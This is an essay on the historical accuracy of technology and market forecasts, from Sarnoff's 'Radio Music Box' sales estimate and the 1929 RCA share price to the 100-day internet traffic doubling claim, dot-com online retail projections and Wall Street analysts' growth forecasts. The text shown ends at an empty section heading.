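David Sarnoff joined American Marconi as an office boy in 1906 and became president of RCA in 1930. In a memo to his superiors, he proposed selling families a "Radio Music Box" that would receive concerts, lectures and baseball scores. He estimated that there were 15 million American families and calculated that if one million of them, or 7%, bought a set at $75, sales would total $75 million.

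Sarnoff also wrote that nobody could estimate the total business before trying the plan, so his $75 million figure was closer to an illustration than a forecast. Later accounts presented it as a firmer prediction. Time's *The General* reports that he predicted sales of $75 million within three years and that actual sales were $83 million. Jome's figures for RCA's equipment sales are $11.3 million in 1922, $22.5 million in 1923 and $50.7 million in 1924. Their total of $84.5 million gives a size error (forecast divided by actual sales) of 0.89, but it includes some equipment for foreign telegraph stations.

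This score depends on when the three years began, and historians disagree about when Sarnoff wrote the memo. Sarnoff sometimes dated it to September 1915. The historian Gleason Archer, who printed the text in 1938, dated it to 1916, but he never saw the original, and his version contains no deadline. According to earlyradiohistory.us, a search of Sarnoff's papers found a short note of November 1916 mentioning a "music box scheme", but no detailed version earlier than a business review of January 1920. Magoun (2001), in *Pushing Technology*, reads the 1916 note as a reminder of an earlier discussion and thinks a proposal in 1915 would have been unsurprising.

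Dating the idea early makes it more impressive, but it also makes the sales forecast less accurate. Even if the forecast's three years began in January 1920, RCA's recorded equipment sales for 1921 and 1922 came to less than $13 million, and the company's total did not reach the predicted $75 million until 1924. The forecast looks accurate only because people count from 1922, when sales took off.

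Sarnoff's other predictions were mixed. He expected a loudspeaker to make headphones unnecessary, but in 1923 American manufacturers still made nearly four headsets for every loudspeaker. He thought $75 would buy a complete outfit with an antenna. RCA's first popular set did cost $75, but The College of New Jersey's *Aeriola Senior Receiver Radio* notes that the buyer had to buy the vacuum tube, antenna, batteries and headset separately.

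### Who would pay for the programmes

In the memo, Sarnoff assumed that profits from selling sets would pay for the broadcasts. He developed this idea in a June 1922 letter, printed in his collected papers as *National Broadcasting Envisaged*. He rejected voluntary payments by listeners because a broadcaster, unlike a gas company, could not cut off a household that stopped paying. He suggested instead that RCA, its manufacturing partners and its licensees give 2% of their radio sales to a separate broadcasting company. He hoped that a rich benefactor might eventually add an endowment.

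Jome also wanted the industry to pay, through a tax on gross sales. J. H. Dellinger of the US Bureau of Standards argued in 1923 that advertisers did not need radio because they already had newspapers and the mail. But an RCA committee concluded that the company could not raise outside money for broadcasting without going into the advertising business, and advertising became American radio's main source of income.

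Retail spending on radio equipment fell by 76% between 1929 and 1932, while the number of homes with a radio rose by 80%, so a levy on sales would have failed just as the audience was growing fastest. Sarnoff had been roughly right about how much equipment people would buy but wrong about how broadcasting would make money.

### How large the market could grow

Forecasters in the mid-1920s did not know how many people already had radios, because listeners needed no licence and many built their own sets. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, told Congress in March 1924 that there were certainly three to five million receivers. Jome mocks an observer who saw aerials on nine-tenths of New York's tenement buildings and concluded that nine-tenths of the tenants owned radios. Later statistics for 1924 also differ. Caldwell counts 2.5 million homes with radio, while the Census Bureau's *Radio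 and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Households With Sets* gives 1.25 million.

Sales forecasts are easier to check. Roger Babson, a well-known business forecaster, expected Americans to spend $350 million on radio in 1924. Charles Porter, executive secretary of the Radio Manufacturers Association, predicted that the business would exceed $700 million in 1925. The table compares these forecasts and Sarnoff's with the figures from Jome and Caldwell.

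| Forecast | Forecast value | Actual value | Size error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarnoff: RCA sales over three years, counted from 1922 | $75 million | $84.5 million | 0.89 |
| Sarnoff, June 1922: RCA sales in 1923 | $20 million | $22.5 million | 0.89 |
| Babson: US retail spending in 1924 | $350 million | $358 million | 0.98 |
| Porter: US radio business in 1925 | $700 million | $430 million | 1.63 |

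Porter forecast that the radio industry's business would grow 75% in 1925, from the $400 million his association estimated for 1924 to $700 million. It grew 20%, and spending did not pass $700 million until 1929, four years later than he forecast. If Porter meant factory prices, which Jome assumed were about half of retail prices, his forecast of the industry's size was off by about twice as much.

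Four forecasts are too few to measure a bias. Their geometric mean is 1.06, but removing Porter's would lower it to 0.92. Sarnoff's $75 million forecast is famous partly because it seemed to come true and he liked telling the story. All four forecasts date from 1925 or earlier, so they cannot show what insiders expected at the height of the mania in 1928 and 1929.

Jome, a Denison University professor from outside the industry, tried to work out where growth would stop. He defined saturation as the point at which sales came only from replacing old sets and from population growth. He thought radio had not reached that point, but that the novelty was wearing off, sets were getting cheaper, and members of one family would seldom want a set each. He saw no reason for people to spend more on radio than on musical instruments, so he estimated the possible market at about $450 million a year at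 retail prices.

Spending reached $843 million in 1929 and fell to $200 million in 1932, but it averaged $455 million a year from 1926 to 1940. Jome had not set a date for his forecast, and its closeness to this average is partly luck. He expected families to stop at one radio, but by 1940 Americans had 10.5 million extra sets at home and 6.5 million in cars, according to Time's *Who Listens*. Prices fell far enough to keep total spending near his figure.

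### Fear of a full market

By the end of 1929 the radio industry had made too many sets. Cater, chief statistician at a stockbroking firm, estimated in *The Investor Looks at Radio* (*Radio Broadcast*, April 1930) that more than a million remained unsold and that the industry's factories could make over 15 million a year. He believed that 12 million of the country's 24 million homes already had a radio and that several million others would never be able to afford one. At the 1929 rate of sales, every likely buyer would have a set within a few years. The trade magazine's editor inserted a note in the middle of the article saying that the unsold sets were selling at a satisfactory rate.

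Cater's figure of 12 million homes with radio matched the census count of April 1930, but he underestimated the total number of homes in the country, which he put at 24 million. The Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media* (2003) gives the share with radio in 1930 as 39%, not half. The number of homes with radio passed 24 million in 1937.

| Year | Homes with radio | Sets sold | Average price of a set | Retail spending on radio equipment |
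| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1925 | 2.75 million | 2.0 million | $83 | $430 million |
| 1929 | 10.25 million | 4.4 million | $136 | $843 million |
| 1930 | 12.0 million | 3.8 million | $78 | $496 million |
| 1932 | 18.45 million | 3.0 million | $47 | $200 million |
| 1940 | 28.0 million | 11.8 million | $38 | $584 million |

The home counts come from the Census Bureau, and the other columns come from Caldwell's figures. The 28 million homes with radios in 1940 made up between 73% and 85% of all homes, depending on the source.

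The fear of a full market was wrong about ownership but closer to right about revenue, since spending did not pass its 1929 level until 1947. Cater had hoped that better sets would make the old ones obsolete, and something like this seems to have happened. The industry sold 14 million sets from 1930 to 1933, while the number of homes with radio rose by about seven million. It is hard to give Cater full credit for predicting the fall in revenue, because the Depression would have hurt sales even in a market that was far from full.

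### Television

Radio companies hoped to sell television next. Anyone who expected around 1930 that it would soon reach ordinary homes was at least 15 years too early, because only 8,000 American households had a set in 1946. The government caused part of the delay by stopping the production of civilian receivers from 1942 to 1945. Television then spread faster than radio had, from 9% of households in 1950 to 87% in 1960. The record of dated, checkable predictions from around 1930 is too thin to show how many insiders expected television soon, or how wrong they were as a group.

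A confident forecast can commit the forecaster to little. At the end of 1939, Sarnoff predicted that more people would see and hear the 1940 presidential candidates by television than had heard the 1920 election results by radio, Motion Picture Daily reported. A few thousand viewers might have been enough to prove him right, although the prediction sounds like a forecast of a mass audience. Only 60,000 homes had a radio even in 1922, so the audience in 1920 must have been tiny.

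### Were the prices of 1929 reasonable?

After the 1929 crash, the Yale economist Irving Fisher blamed it on investors who had borrowed too much to buy shares. He argued that expected earnings justified between two-thirds and three-quarters of the rise in share prices from 1926 to September 1929. Sirkin (1975), in *The Stock Market of 1929 Revisited*, tested this view on 29 of the large companies in the Dow Jones index.

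Sirkin asked how fast earnings would have had to grow to justify each company's price-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by yearly earnings per share. His method assumes that earnings grow at a high rate g for n years and then at a normal rate. In symbols:

price ÷ earnings = d × (k + k² + … + kⁿ) + m × kⁿ, where k = (1 + g) ÷ (1 + r)

Here d is the fraction of earnings paid out as dividends, r is the yearly return investors require, and m is the price-earnings ratio once growth returns to normal. Sirkin set d at one half, r at 9% and m at either 12 or 15.

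On 2 September 1929, close to the peak, the median ratio for the 29 companies was about 15. Growth of 10% a year for five years would have justified that ratio if m was 12, and 6% would have been enough if m was 15. The companies' median growth since 1925 had been 8.9%, so investors did not have to be wildly optimistic to pay the typical price. Sirkin concluded that only about a fifth of the companies were clearly overvalued.

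RCA almost certainly belonged to that fifth. Its ratio was 60 at its highest price of the year, the second highest of the 29. The company had never paid a dividend on its common shares, so d was zero. With m at 15 and ten years of rapid growth, the equation becomes:

60 = 15 × k¹⁰, so k = 1.149 and g = 25% a year

RCA's earnings per share had grown by 22% a year since 1924, or 16% a year since 1925. Investors would have had to expect even faster growth for another decade, enough to multiply earnings more than ninefold. Instead, RCA earned $1.59 a common share in 1929, and from 1931 to 1933 it had nothing left for common shareholders after allowing for preferred dividends, according to Radio Annual (1938). It earned 42 cents a share in 1937 and paid its first common dividend, of 20 cents, that December. Growth of 25% a year would have brought 1937 earnings to about $9.60 a share, so the size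 error of the forecast implied by the price was about 23.

Rappoport and White (1991), in *Was There a Bubble in the 1929 Stock Market?*, argue that the whole market was overpriced. They looked at brokers' loans, which financed share purchases and were secured by the shares. Lenders normally charged about the same for these loans as for other short-term loans, but in 1928 and 1929 they charged much more. Brokers also seem to have required investors to put down more of their own money. Rappoport and White infer that lenders feared a crash, and calculate that a bubble made up roughly half of the Dow Jones index in the third quarter of 1929. They add that several company presidents announced that their own companies' shares were grossly overvalued, so not all insiders encouraged the mania.

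Rappoport and White's evidence is stronger on what lenders feared than on whether buyers were irrational. Standard statistical tests, which compare share prices with dividends over longer periods, find no bubble in the same data. Rappoport and White concede that expectations of some large but uncertain event could have raised both share prices and loan rates, although they found no plausible candidate except the crash. Fisher's defenders can also point out that hardly anyone foresaw the Depression, so even reasonable earnings forecasts made in 1929 would have turned out far too high.

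That defence is weaker for RCA. Even without a Depression, its share price required a decade of extraordinary growth in an industry that had around 3,000 manufacturers by the mid-1920s and more factories than it could use by 1930. The number of radios sold fell by about a third between 1929 and 1932, but the average price of a set fell by about two-thirds. Households benefited from the cheaper sets, and the number with a radio kept rising while RCA's shareholders lost nearly all of their investment.

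## Forecasts of internet traffic and online shopping, 1995 to 2010

Until the end of 1994, the US National Science Foundation paid for the internet's main American backbone, the long-distance network that joins local networks, and published how much data it carried. Private companies then took over and kept their figures secret, so nobody knew the total traffic, just as nobody in the mid-1920s knew how many homes had a radio.

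Investors put money into companies that sold things online and telecommunications companies that carried internet data. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index nearly doubled in 1999, peaked in March 2000 and ended that year at less than half its peak, according to Hecht's *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference*. Forecasts based on the boom's most widely repeated estimate of traffic growth would have been thousands of times too high. Forecasts of online shopping were too low in 1997 and up to three times too high by 2000, although part of the later error comes from disagreement about what counts as shopping.

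### Doubling every 100 days

*The Emerging Digital Economy*, an April 1998 US Commerce Department report by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, stated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It credited the estimate to UUNET, a backbone company owned by WorldCom. The Associated Press led its story on the report with the figure and attributed it to the government.

Odlyzko, who later researched railways, was then at the laboratories of the telephone company AT&T. In a 2010 message to a mailing list of network engineers, he traced the Commerce Department's figure to a paper by the software company Inktomi, which credited Mike O'Dell of UUNET. Coffman and Odlyzko point out in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1999) that Inktomi used no data from after 1996.

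That matters because traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, and then it slowed. In this table, the figures up to 2000 come from Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet* (2001). The later ones are estimates by the Minnesota Internet Traffic Studies, as given in *Internet traffic*. A terabyte is a trillion bytes.

| Year-end | US internet traffic, terabytes a month |
| --- | --- |
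| 1990 | 1 |
| 1994 | 16.3 |
| 1996 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |
| 2006 | 450,000–800,000 |
| 2008 | 1,200,000–1,800,000 |
| 2010 | 2,600,000–3,100,000 |

Traffic grew 92-fold in the two years to December 1996, which works out at one doubling every 112 days. Before and after that spurt it roughly doubled each year. The two rates sound less different than they are:

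100-day doubling: 365 ÷ 100 = 3.65 doublings a year, and 2^3.65 = 12.6-fold growth a year

Over five years: 2^18.25 = about 310,000-fold, compared with 2^5 = 32-fold for yearly doubling

A five-year forecast that used the first rate when the second was correct would have been almost 10,000 times too high. Forecasts that extrapolate from a doubling time, as many AI forecasts now do, are very sensitive to errors in that doubling time.

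Public data were enough to check the claim. Coffman and Odlyzko started from the measured traffic of late 1994 and doubled it every three months. At that rate, each of about 150 million American users would have been receiving 5 million bits a second around the clock by the end of 2000. Most users had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second, and Odlyzko estimates in *Internet growth* that they were typically online for less than an hour a day.

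Senior people kept repeating the claim anyway. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote in 2000 that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days in 1999. James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fibre could not possibly meet demand within the next few years. If he had been right, very high profit forecasts for companies like his would have been reasonable. In March 2000 the chairman of the London Internet Exchange, where networks hand traffic to one another, said that traffic at his exchange was doubling about every 100 days. In *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko compared this with the exchange's published statistics, which implied a doubling time of roughly 180 to 230 days.

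### Traffic and capacity

Part of the confusion came from the word "growth". In another 2010 message, Odlyzko explained that between 1997 and 2001 O'Dell and John Sidgmore, a senior WorldCom executive, were mostly talking about growth in the capacity of UUNET's own network. Journalists and the public thought they meant traffic on the whole internet. Even specialists misunderstood. After a 1998 talk by Sidgmore, the engineer Bob Lucky asked him about traffic, and Sidgmore answered about capacity without either man noticing.

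Capacity can grow faster than traffic for a while, but UUNET's capacity claims were implausible too. O'Dell said in 2000 that traffic was doubling each year while capacity had to grow eightfold. In early 2001 the company advertised enough high-speed links to circle the earth ten times, or about 250,000 miles. If the network had grown eightfold every year since the end of 1994, it would have begun with about one mile of such links. (Odlyzko, who thought of this check, seems to have counted seven years of growth instead of six, and got an eighth of a mile.)

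According to Odlyzko's *Technology manias* (2008), O'Dell also predicted, in a May 2000 talk, growth of between a million-fold and ten-million-fold over the next five years. Even the lower figure requires a doubling every three months. O'Dell said in the same talk that UUNET's capacity was doubling every four months, which would give growth of only about 33,000-fold over five years. If the forecast was about traffic, it was far too high, since US traffic grew between 13-fold and 40-fold in the six years to the end of 2006.

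Coffman and Odlyzko had no access to the carriers' records, so they estimated traffic from public information. One of their checks began with about 20 million home accounts, each online for 25 hours a month and downloading 5,000 bits a second on average. This gave about 1,000 terabytes a month, and they assumed that offices generated at least as much. They also looked at the public exchange points, where traffic was roughly doubling each year. Traffic from the United States to the Swiss academic network, which published good statistics, grew by 88% a year between 1996 and 2001, and large additions to capacity barely changed the rate. When the British academic network doubled its transatlantic capacity in 1998, traffic rose by less than a third, although the network's press release implied that users had nearly filled the new link within days.

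By "doubling each year" they meant anything from 70% to 150% annual growth. Even that wide range excludes the 1,160% a year that 100-day doubling implies. Other researchers reached similar conclusions.

Coffman and Odlyzko's own forecasts had a mixed record. Their estimate that data would overtake voice calls on American long-distance networks around 2002 was on course at the end of 2000. In 2001 they wrote that there were reasonable arguments for traffic continuing to double each year for the rest of the decade. That would have produced between 20 and 36 million terabytes a month by the end of 2010, about ten times the actual figure. Traffic grew by an average of about 59% a year, slightly below the lowest growth rate in their range. At the 2011 growth rate of a little over 30%, traffic would have reached the forecast level about eight years late. The best-known sceptics of the boom were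 too optimistic about the following decade, though their error was far smaller than the one they had exposed.

### What the engineers knew

In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of the engineers' mailing list what they had believed at the time, and summarised their answers. People who had joined the industry late, or had worked for small companies, tended to take the 100-day figure seriously. Some had seen very fast growth themselves, including one who remembered traffic at a single business growing 1,000-fold in two years. Veterans at large networks were sure by the late 1990s that the figure was false, because they could watch the traffic that UUNET exchanged with them and talk to its equipment suppliers. They were dismissive of the figure but did not dispute it in public.

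Some kept quiet because they did not want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders. Managers at Genuity, a backbone company, feared that if they reported slower growth, customers would conclude that Genuity was losing ground to its competitors. The figure was also useful inside companies, because a department that expected explosive growth could get money for expansion without much scrutiny. When Odlyzko told AT&T's internet division at the end of 2000 that traffic was only doubling each year, many of those present seemed disappointed, even though AT&T's own internet traffic was growing about fourfold a year, which meant it was gaining market share.

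These recollections are ten years old and come from people who chose to reply, so they probably overstate how many engineers knew the truth. But they suggest that insiders' public forecasts were a poor guide to what the best-informed insiders privately thought. By contrast, many railway insiders in the 1840s seem to have believed the railway forecasts.

Forecasting habits inside companies also changed during the boom. Odlyzko believed, but was still trying to confirm, that before 1995 engineers at one large carrier used to double the marketing department's forecasts. At the peak of the boom, the marketers told the engineers to plan for twice the capacity the engineers thought necessary.

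### The fibre glut

Telecommunications companies laid more than $90 billion of fibre in four years, and Merrill Lynch estimated that only 2.6% of it was in use, according to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*. Such estimates depend on how one counts. A single fibre can carry many channels, each on its own wavelength of light, and companies add the equipment to light each channel only when they need it. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* reports an estimate by the research firm TeleGeography that 10% of fibres carried traffic and only 10% of the channels on those fibres were lit. On that basis, companies were using about 1% of the fibre's theoretical capacity. But unlit fibre can't carry traffic until somebody buys equipment for it, so a network could have a large theoretical surplus and still be congested on some routes.

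Prices fell quickly. A high-speed link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and $194,000 in 2002, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Odlyzko estimated the waste on long-distance fibre at about $100 billion. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12 billion in debt, and WorldCom filed that July after an accounting fraud of about $11 billion.

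Global Crossing failed even though its forecast of demand was sound. In a 2023 message to the same mailing list, Odlyzko wrote that the company had planned for traffic to double each year, which it did. The company also assumed that competitors would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits, but they did not, and many of them entered the market because they expected much faster growth. Global Crossing's accurate forecast gave investors little protection against rivals that were building on a false one. The older British railways had similarly lost business to the lines of the 1840s.

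Traffic was also a poor guide to revenue. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that at the end of 2000, American mobile phones carried about one-twentieth as much data as the internet backbones. But mobile companies took in $49 billion a year, while internet connections brought in less than $25 billion.

After the crash, forecasters disagreed about how long the surplus would last. In September 2001 the consulting firm TeleChoice predicted that traffic would use up most of the available capacity on the main American routes within three years, according to eWEEK's *Study* (2001). *Is Fiber Glut Real?* notes that TeleChoice's top telecommunications client was Williams Communications, a carrier with capacity to sell. Odlyzko thought in 2001 that the glut would take a long time to absorb, although he and Coffman also wrote that supply and demand might roughly balance within a few years if traffic kept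 doubling.

Traffic caught up in stages. In February 2006, more than a year after TeleChoice's deadline, the heaviest users still had more than enough lit fibre, but buyers said prices had started to rise, according to *Light at End of Fiber Slump* (2006). Two months later, Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* (2006) reported that companies were beginning to use their spare fibre. Companies laid relatively little new fibre for most of the decade, and much of the old capacity was still unlit when construction picked up again, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Odlyzko's impression in 2023 was that much of the fibre laid around 2000 never carried any traffic because better fibre became available, although companies threaded some of the new fibre through empty ducts left over from the boom.

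The traffic figures help explain the length of the delay. If a company believed at the end of 2000 that traffic was doubling every 100 days, and built enough capacity for one more year of that growth, it would have allowed for 12.6 times the existing traffic. Actual traffic reached that level in about 2005. Capacity for two years of such growth would have lasted until about 2012.

### Forecasts of online shopping

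At first, online shopping grew much faster than market researchers expected. In 1997 Forrester Research predicted that Americans would spend $7.2 billion online in 2000, and Jupiter Communications predicted $15.6 billion. Richtmyer (2000), in *Online sales on the rise*, reports that by August 2000 Forrester expected the year's total to be $38.8 billion and Jupiter $28 billion.

By then, both firms had raised their long-range forecasts. Forrester's *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004* (1999) started from sales of $20.2 billion in 1999, so it required sales to grow 56% a year for five years. Forrester's *The Web And Web-Enabled Devices Will Generate $269 Billion In Sales* (2000) forecast sales for 2005 and raised the estimate for 2000 again, to $44.8 billion. The Forrester analyst Evie Black Dykema said online retailers had been "dropping like flies all year", but she thought online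 retail itself was healthy.

These forecasts can be judged against figures from the Census Bureau or from Forrester. The Census Bureau's count of online retail sales, which excludes travel, was about $28 billion in 2000, $58 billion in 2003, $73 billion in 2004, $91 billion in 2005 and $170 billion in 2010. Forrester's totals were much larger, apparently because they covered more kinds of purchase. In 2004 Forrester predicted that sales would "more than double" to $316 billion by 2010, so its total for 2004 was below $158 billion. If sales grew at a steady rate to the 2010 figure, its total for 2005 would be at most about $177 billion.

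| Forecast | Forecast value | Size error, official sales | Timing, official sales | Size error, firm's own later figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forrester, 1997, for 2000 | $7.2 billion | 0.26 | About 1 year early | 0.16 |
| Jupiter, 1997, for 2000 | $15.6 billion | 0.56 | Less than 1 year early | 0.56 |
| Forrester, 1999, for 2004 | $184 billion | 2.5 | 7 years late | At least 1.2 |
| Jupiter, 2000, for 2003 | $86.3 billion | 1.5 | 2 years late | – |
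| Forrester, August 2000, for 2003 | $143.8 billion | 2.5 | 6 years late | – |
| Forrester, later in 2000, for 2005 | $269 billion | 3.0 | 9 years late | About 1.5 |
| Forrester, 2004, for 2010 | $316 billion | 1.9 | 5 years late | – |

Forrester's 1999 forecast came true seven years late on the official figures, but only one or two years late on Forrester's own wider measure, assuming growth of 12% to 20% a year. On the same basis, the forecast for 2005 was two to four years late.

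The size error of 3.0 in the $269 billion forecast is the product of a difference in definition and an error in growth. Forrester's estimate for 2000 was already 1.6 times the official figure. Forrester then expected sales to grow sixfold in five years, but official sales grew 3.25-fold, so it overestimated growth by a factor of about 1.85. Only the overestimate of growth is clearly a forecasting error.

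The 2004 forecast does better by the same method. Forrester expected sales to slightly more than double in six years, and sales in the official figures rose 2.3-fold despite the recession of 2008 and 2009. The size error of 1.9 therefore seems to come almost entirely from the difference in definition.

Forecasters were too low in 1997 and too high in 1999 and 2000, probably because they overcorrected. The U.S. Department of Commerce said in its second report on the subject that electronic commerce had outgrown "almost everyone's expectations". After an error that large, forecasters would naturally give more weight to recent growth, but the boom itself had produced some of that growth. Vipul Patel, Jupiter's director of forecasting, told Richtmyer that internet companies' heavy spending on marketing had caused an "almost artificial jump" in online shopping, and warned that growth might slow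 if the money ran out. Jupiter's forecast of $86.3 billion for 2003 was much closer to the official figure than Forrester's $143.8 billion.

### The New York University study

Joel Steckel, a marketing professor at New York University, published a more cautious forecast around the start of 2000. He expected online purchasing to grow by 50% in 2000, by 30% a year for the next year or two, and by 20% a year for a year or two after that, according to ClickZ's *Consumer E-Commerce Growth Expectations May Be Unrealistic*. Steckel used a diffusion model, which assumes that a few people adopt a new product after hearing about it in the media and then influence others by word of mouth. Growth slows as fewer people are left to adopt it. He noted that the spread of home computers was already slowing.

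Steckel modelled the number of online buyers, not the amount they spent. He expected that number to roughly triple in four years, whereas the Dataquest division of the research firm Gartner expected online spending to rise more than tenfold by 2003. He said both forecasts could be right only if each buyer bought far more.

Forrester's 1999 forecast assumed that average spending per online shopping household would rise 3.2-fold, from $1,167 to $3,738, as people began to buy groceries and other everyday goods online. It also projected that the number of households shopping online would rise 2.9-fold, from 17 million to 49 million, which is close to Steckel's figure. The main disagreement was therefore about how much each customer would spend.

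Steckel's growth rates were too low for 2000, when Forrester's estimates of sales more than doubled, but they were good after that. Two years of growth at 30% and two at 20% would multiply the number of buyers by 2.4, and official sales grew 2.6-fold between 2000 and 2004. The close match is partly luck, because he was forecasting buyers, not spending. Gartner's forecast was much too high by either the official figures or Forrester's. Official sales only doubled between 2000 and 2003, and even Forrester's wider total rose less than eightfold in the five years from 1999.

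Not every forecast that Steckel's study challenged was wrong. The research firm eMarketer expected sales to grow 13-fold between 1998 and 2003. It had estimated 1998 sales at $4.5 billion, according to The Register's *Lies, damn lies and…E-commerce revenue predictions*. If the firm was still using that figure, its forecast for 2003 was $58.5 billion, almost exactly the official total.

### Trade between businesses

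Forecasts of trade between businesses were much larger and harder to score. Margherio and colleagues repeated analysts' predictions that companies would trade $300 billion a year over the internet by 2002, but declined to make their own estimate because no statistically valid data existed. According to The Register, Forrester said in December 1998 that internet commerce could reach $3.2 trillion in 2003. That is more than ten times the earlier figure, for a date only one year later.

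Much of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as internet trade. By 1998 businesses were exchanging well over $150 billion of goods and services a year through private networks that transmitted orders and invoices electronically. Moving those orders to the internet could have supplied half of the $300 billion without any new trade. Similarly, if a factory began ordering from its longtime supplier through a website, the full value of each order would count as electronic commerce, although the internet had saved the factory only some paperwork. A forecaster could defend a very wide range of totals by choosing a suitable definition afterwards, so these forecasts are nearly useless for measuring bias.

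### After the crash

Optimism about traffic continued after the crash. According to Caslon, an Australian research firm, Larry Roberts, who had led the development of the internet's predecessor, the Arpanet, estimated in 2001 that traffic was growing fourfold a year and expected this to continue through 2008. Seven years at that rate would multiply traffic by about 16,000. In the eight years to the end of 2008, traffic actually grew between 34-fold and 90-fold.

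Forecasts of online shopping became more moderate. In 2000 Forrester expected sales to grow by about 43% a year until 2005, but in 2004 it expected most categories to grow by 10% to 20% a year. Even the 2004 forecast was more optimistic than the gloomy views of railways in the 1850s.

People were more pessimistic about how internet companies would make money. Odlyzko recalls that in 2000 most people saw no viable business in online search or online advertising. Some radio experts had similar doubts about advertising in the early 1920s.

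## Wall Street analysts' profit forecasts in the dot-com years

The firms that forecast online shopping disagreed about what counted as a sale, so their errors are hard to compare. Stock analysts, who were insiders employed by brokerage firms, left a much better record of their forecasts. Since December 1981, a database called IBES (the Institutional Brokers' Estimate System) has collected their long-term profit forecasts for individual American companies. Researchers can match these forecasts with share prices for 1,310 companies in 1981 and 3,849 in 1997.

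Analysts' forecasts were far too high in ordinary years, and the boom raised them further. Analysts whose employers were selling a company's shares made the worst forecasts, but other analysts were also badly wrong.

### How a growth forecast affects a share price

A long-term growth forecast is the yearly growth in earnings (profit) that an analyst expects over a company's next full business cycle, which IBES takes to be three to five years. For a company that earns $1 a share, a forecast of 15% implies earnings of about $2 a share in five years.

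Small changes in expected growth can move share prices a lot, because investors are paying for many years of future profit. In *How Does the Market Interpret Analysts' Long-term Growth Forecasts?* (2004), the Federal Reserve economist Steven Sharpe uses a standard approximation. If investors expect one extra percentage point of growth a year for n years, the price should rise by about:

0.96 + 0.96² + … + 0.96ⁿ percent

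Sharpe compared analysts' growth forecasts with price-earnings ratios for groups of large American companies in the S&P 500 from 1983 to 2001. Each extra percentage point of forecast growth went with a 4 to 8% higher price-earnings ratio. Investors were valuing shares as if the forecast growth would last five to ten years, longer than the period the forecasts were meant to cover. At 4 to 8% per point, a forecast five points too high could make a share 20 to 40% too expensive.

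### Forecasts in ordinary years

Over 25 years, analysts forecast that S&P 500 earnings would grow by 10 to 12% a year, and they grew by 6%, according to McKinsey's *Equity analysts*. Growth beat the forecast only twice, both times in the recovery from a recession. The forecast growth rate was almost double the actual one, but the size error for earnings themselves was smaller. Taking 11% as the forecast, after five years it would be:

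1.11⁵ ÷ 1.06⁵ = 1.26

At 6% growth, earnings would reach the forecast level about four years late.

An earlier McKinsey study, *Prophets and profits*, found that the error grew with the length of the forecast. Between 1985 and 2000, forecasts of S&P 500 earnings were 10% too high one year ahead, 18% too high two years ahead and 22% too high three years ahead. Excitement about new technology can't fully explain this optimism, because analysts were also too optimistic about 14 specialty chemical makers whose sales were growing by less than 3% a year. The median forecast for these companies was consistently close to 12% annual earnings growth, but the companies never exceeded their five-year forecasts.

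Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, tested whether fast-growing companies keep growing fast. They counted how many American listed companies beat the median growth rate for several years in a row between 1951 and 1998. For earnings growth, 3.0% of companies did so five years running, compared with the 3.1% expected by chance. Even among technology and pharmaceutical companies, the figure was only 4.1%.

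Sales growth was more persistent than profit growth, with 6.3% of companies beating the median five years in a row. A company can keep winning customers by cutting prices, and competitors can take away the profit from a growing market, as Global Crossing's competitors did.

Using data from 1982 to 1998, Chan and his co-authors also sorted companies into five groups by their growth forecasts and followed the surviving companies for five years. The size errors below come from compounding each group's median growth rates.

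| Group | Forecast growth a year | Actual growth a year | Size error after five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest forecasts | 6.0% | 2.0% | 1.21 |
| Second | 10.2% | 6.5% | 1.19 |
| Middle | 12.3% | 6.5% | 1.30 |
| Fourth | 15.1% | 8.0% | 1.37 |
| Highest forecasts | 22.4% | 9.5% | 1.75 |

The forecasts were somewhat informative, since the group of companies with the highest forecasts did grow fastest, with earnings rising 18.3% in the first year. But over five years that group outgrew the lowest by only 7.5 percentage points a year, while analysts had expected a gap of 16.4 points. These results probably make the analysts look more accurate than they were, because about 38% of the companies in the highest group dropped out of the data between the first year and the fifth.

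### The rise in forecasts before 2000

Sharpe reports that the average earnings growth forecast for the S&P 500 rose by almost four percentage points between January 1994 and January 2000, to nearly 15% a year. If earnings had kept growing at their 25-year average of 6%, a forecast of 11% growth would have overestimated earnings five years later by 26%, and a forecast of 15% would have overestimated them by 50%. By this rough estimate, the boom nearly doubled the existing overestimate.

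The forecasts for individual companies were more extreme. Chan and colleagues found that, at the end of 1999, analysts expected a tenth of companies to grow by 40% a year or more for five years. That proportion had a recent precedent, since about a tenth of surviving companies that started with positive earnings had grown that fast in the five years to 1998, counting reinvested dividends. The difficulty was predicting which companies would do it next. If past growth is a poor guide to future growth, forecasts should differ much less from one company to another than the eventual results do.

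Share prices required similar feats. Shares priced at around 100 times forecast earnings made up about 12% of the American market's value. Suppose the ratio falls to a more normal 20 over ten years, the company pays no dividends and investors want a return of 10% a year. Earnings must then grow by a factor of:

(100 ÷ 20) × 1.10¹⁰ = 13, or 29% a year for ten years

Only about one company in twenty had managed this in the past. RCA's share price in 1929 had required growth of 25% a year.

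Investors normally made some allowance for analysts' optimism. McKinsey calculated that actual price-earnings ratios were usually 25% lower than the forecasts would have justified, but not during the bubble of 1999 to 2001. Sharpe's higher estimates imply that the increase in growth forecasts could explain a 32% rise in the market's price-earnings ratio, out of a total rise of more than 50%. He cautions that traders who buy shares because they are rising may have amplified the effect.

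### Slow revisions after the crash

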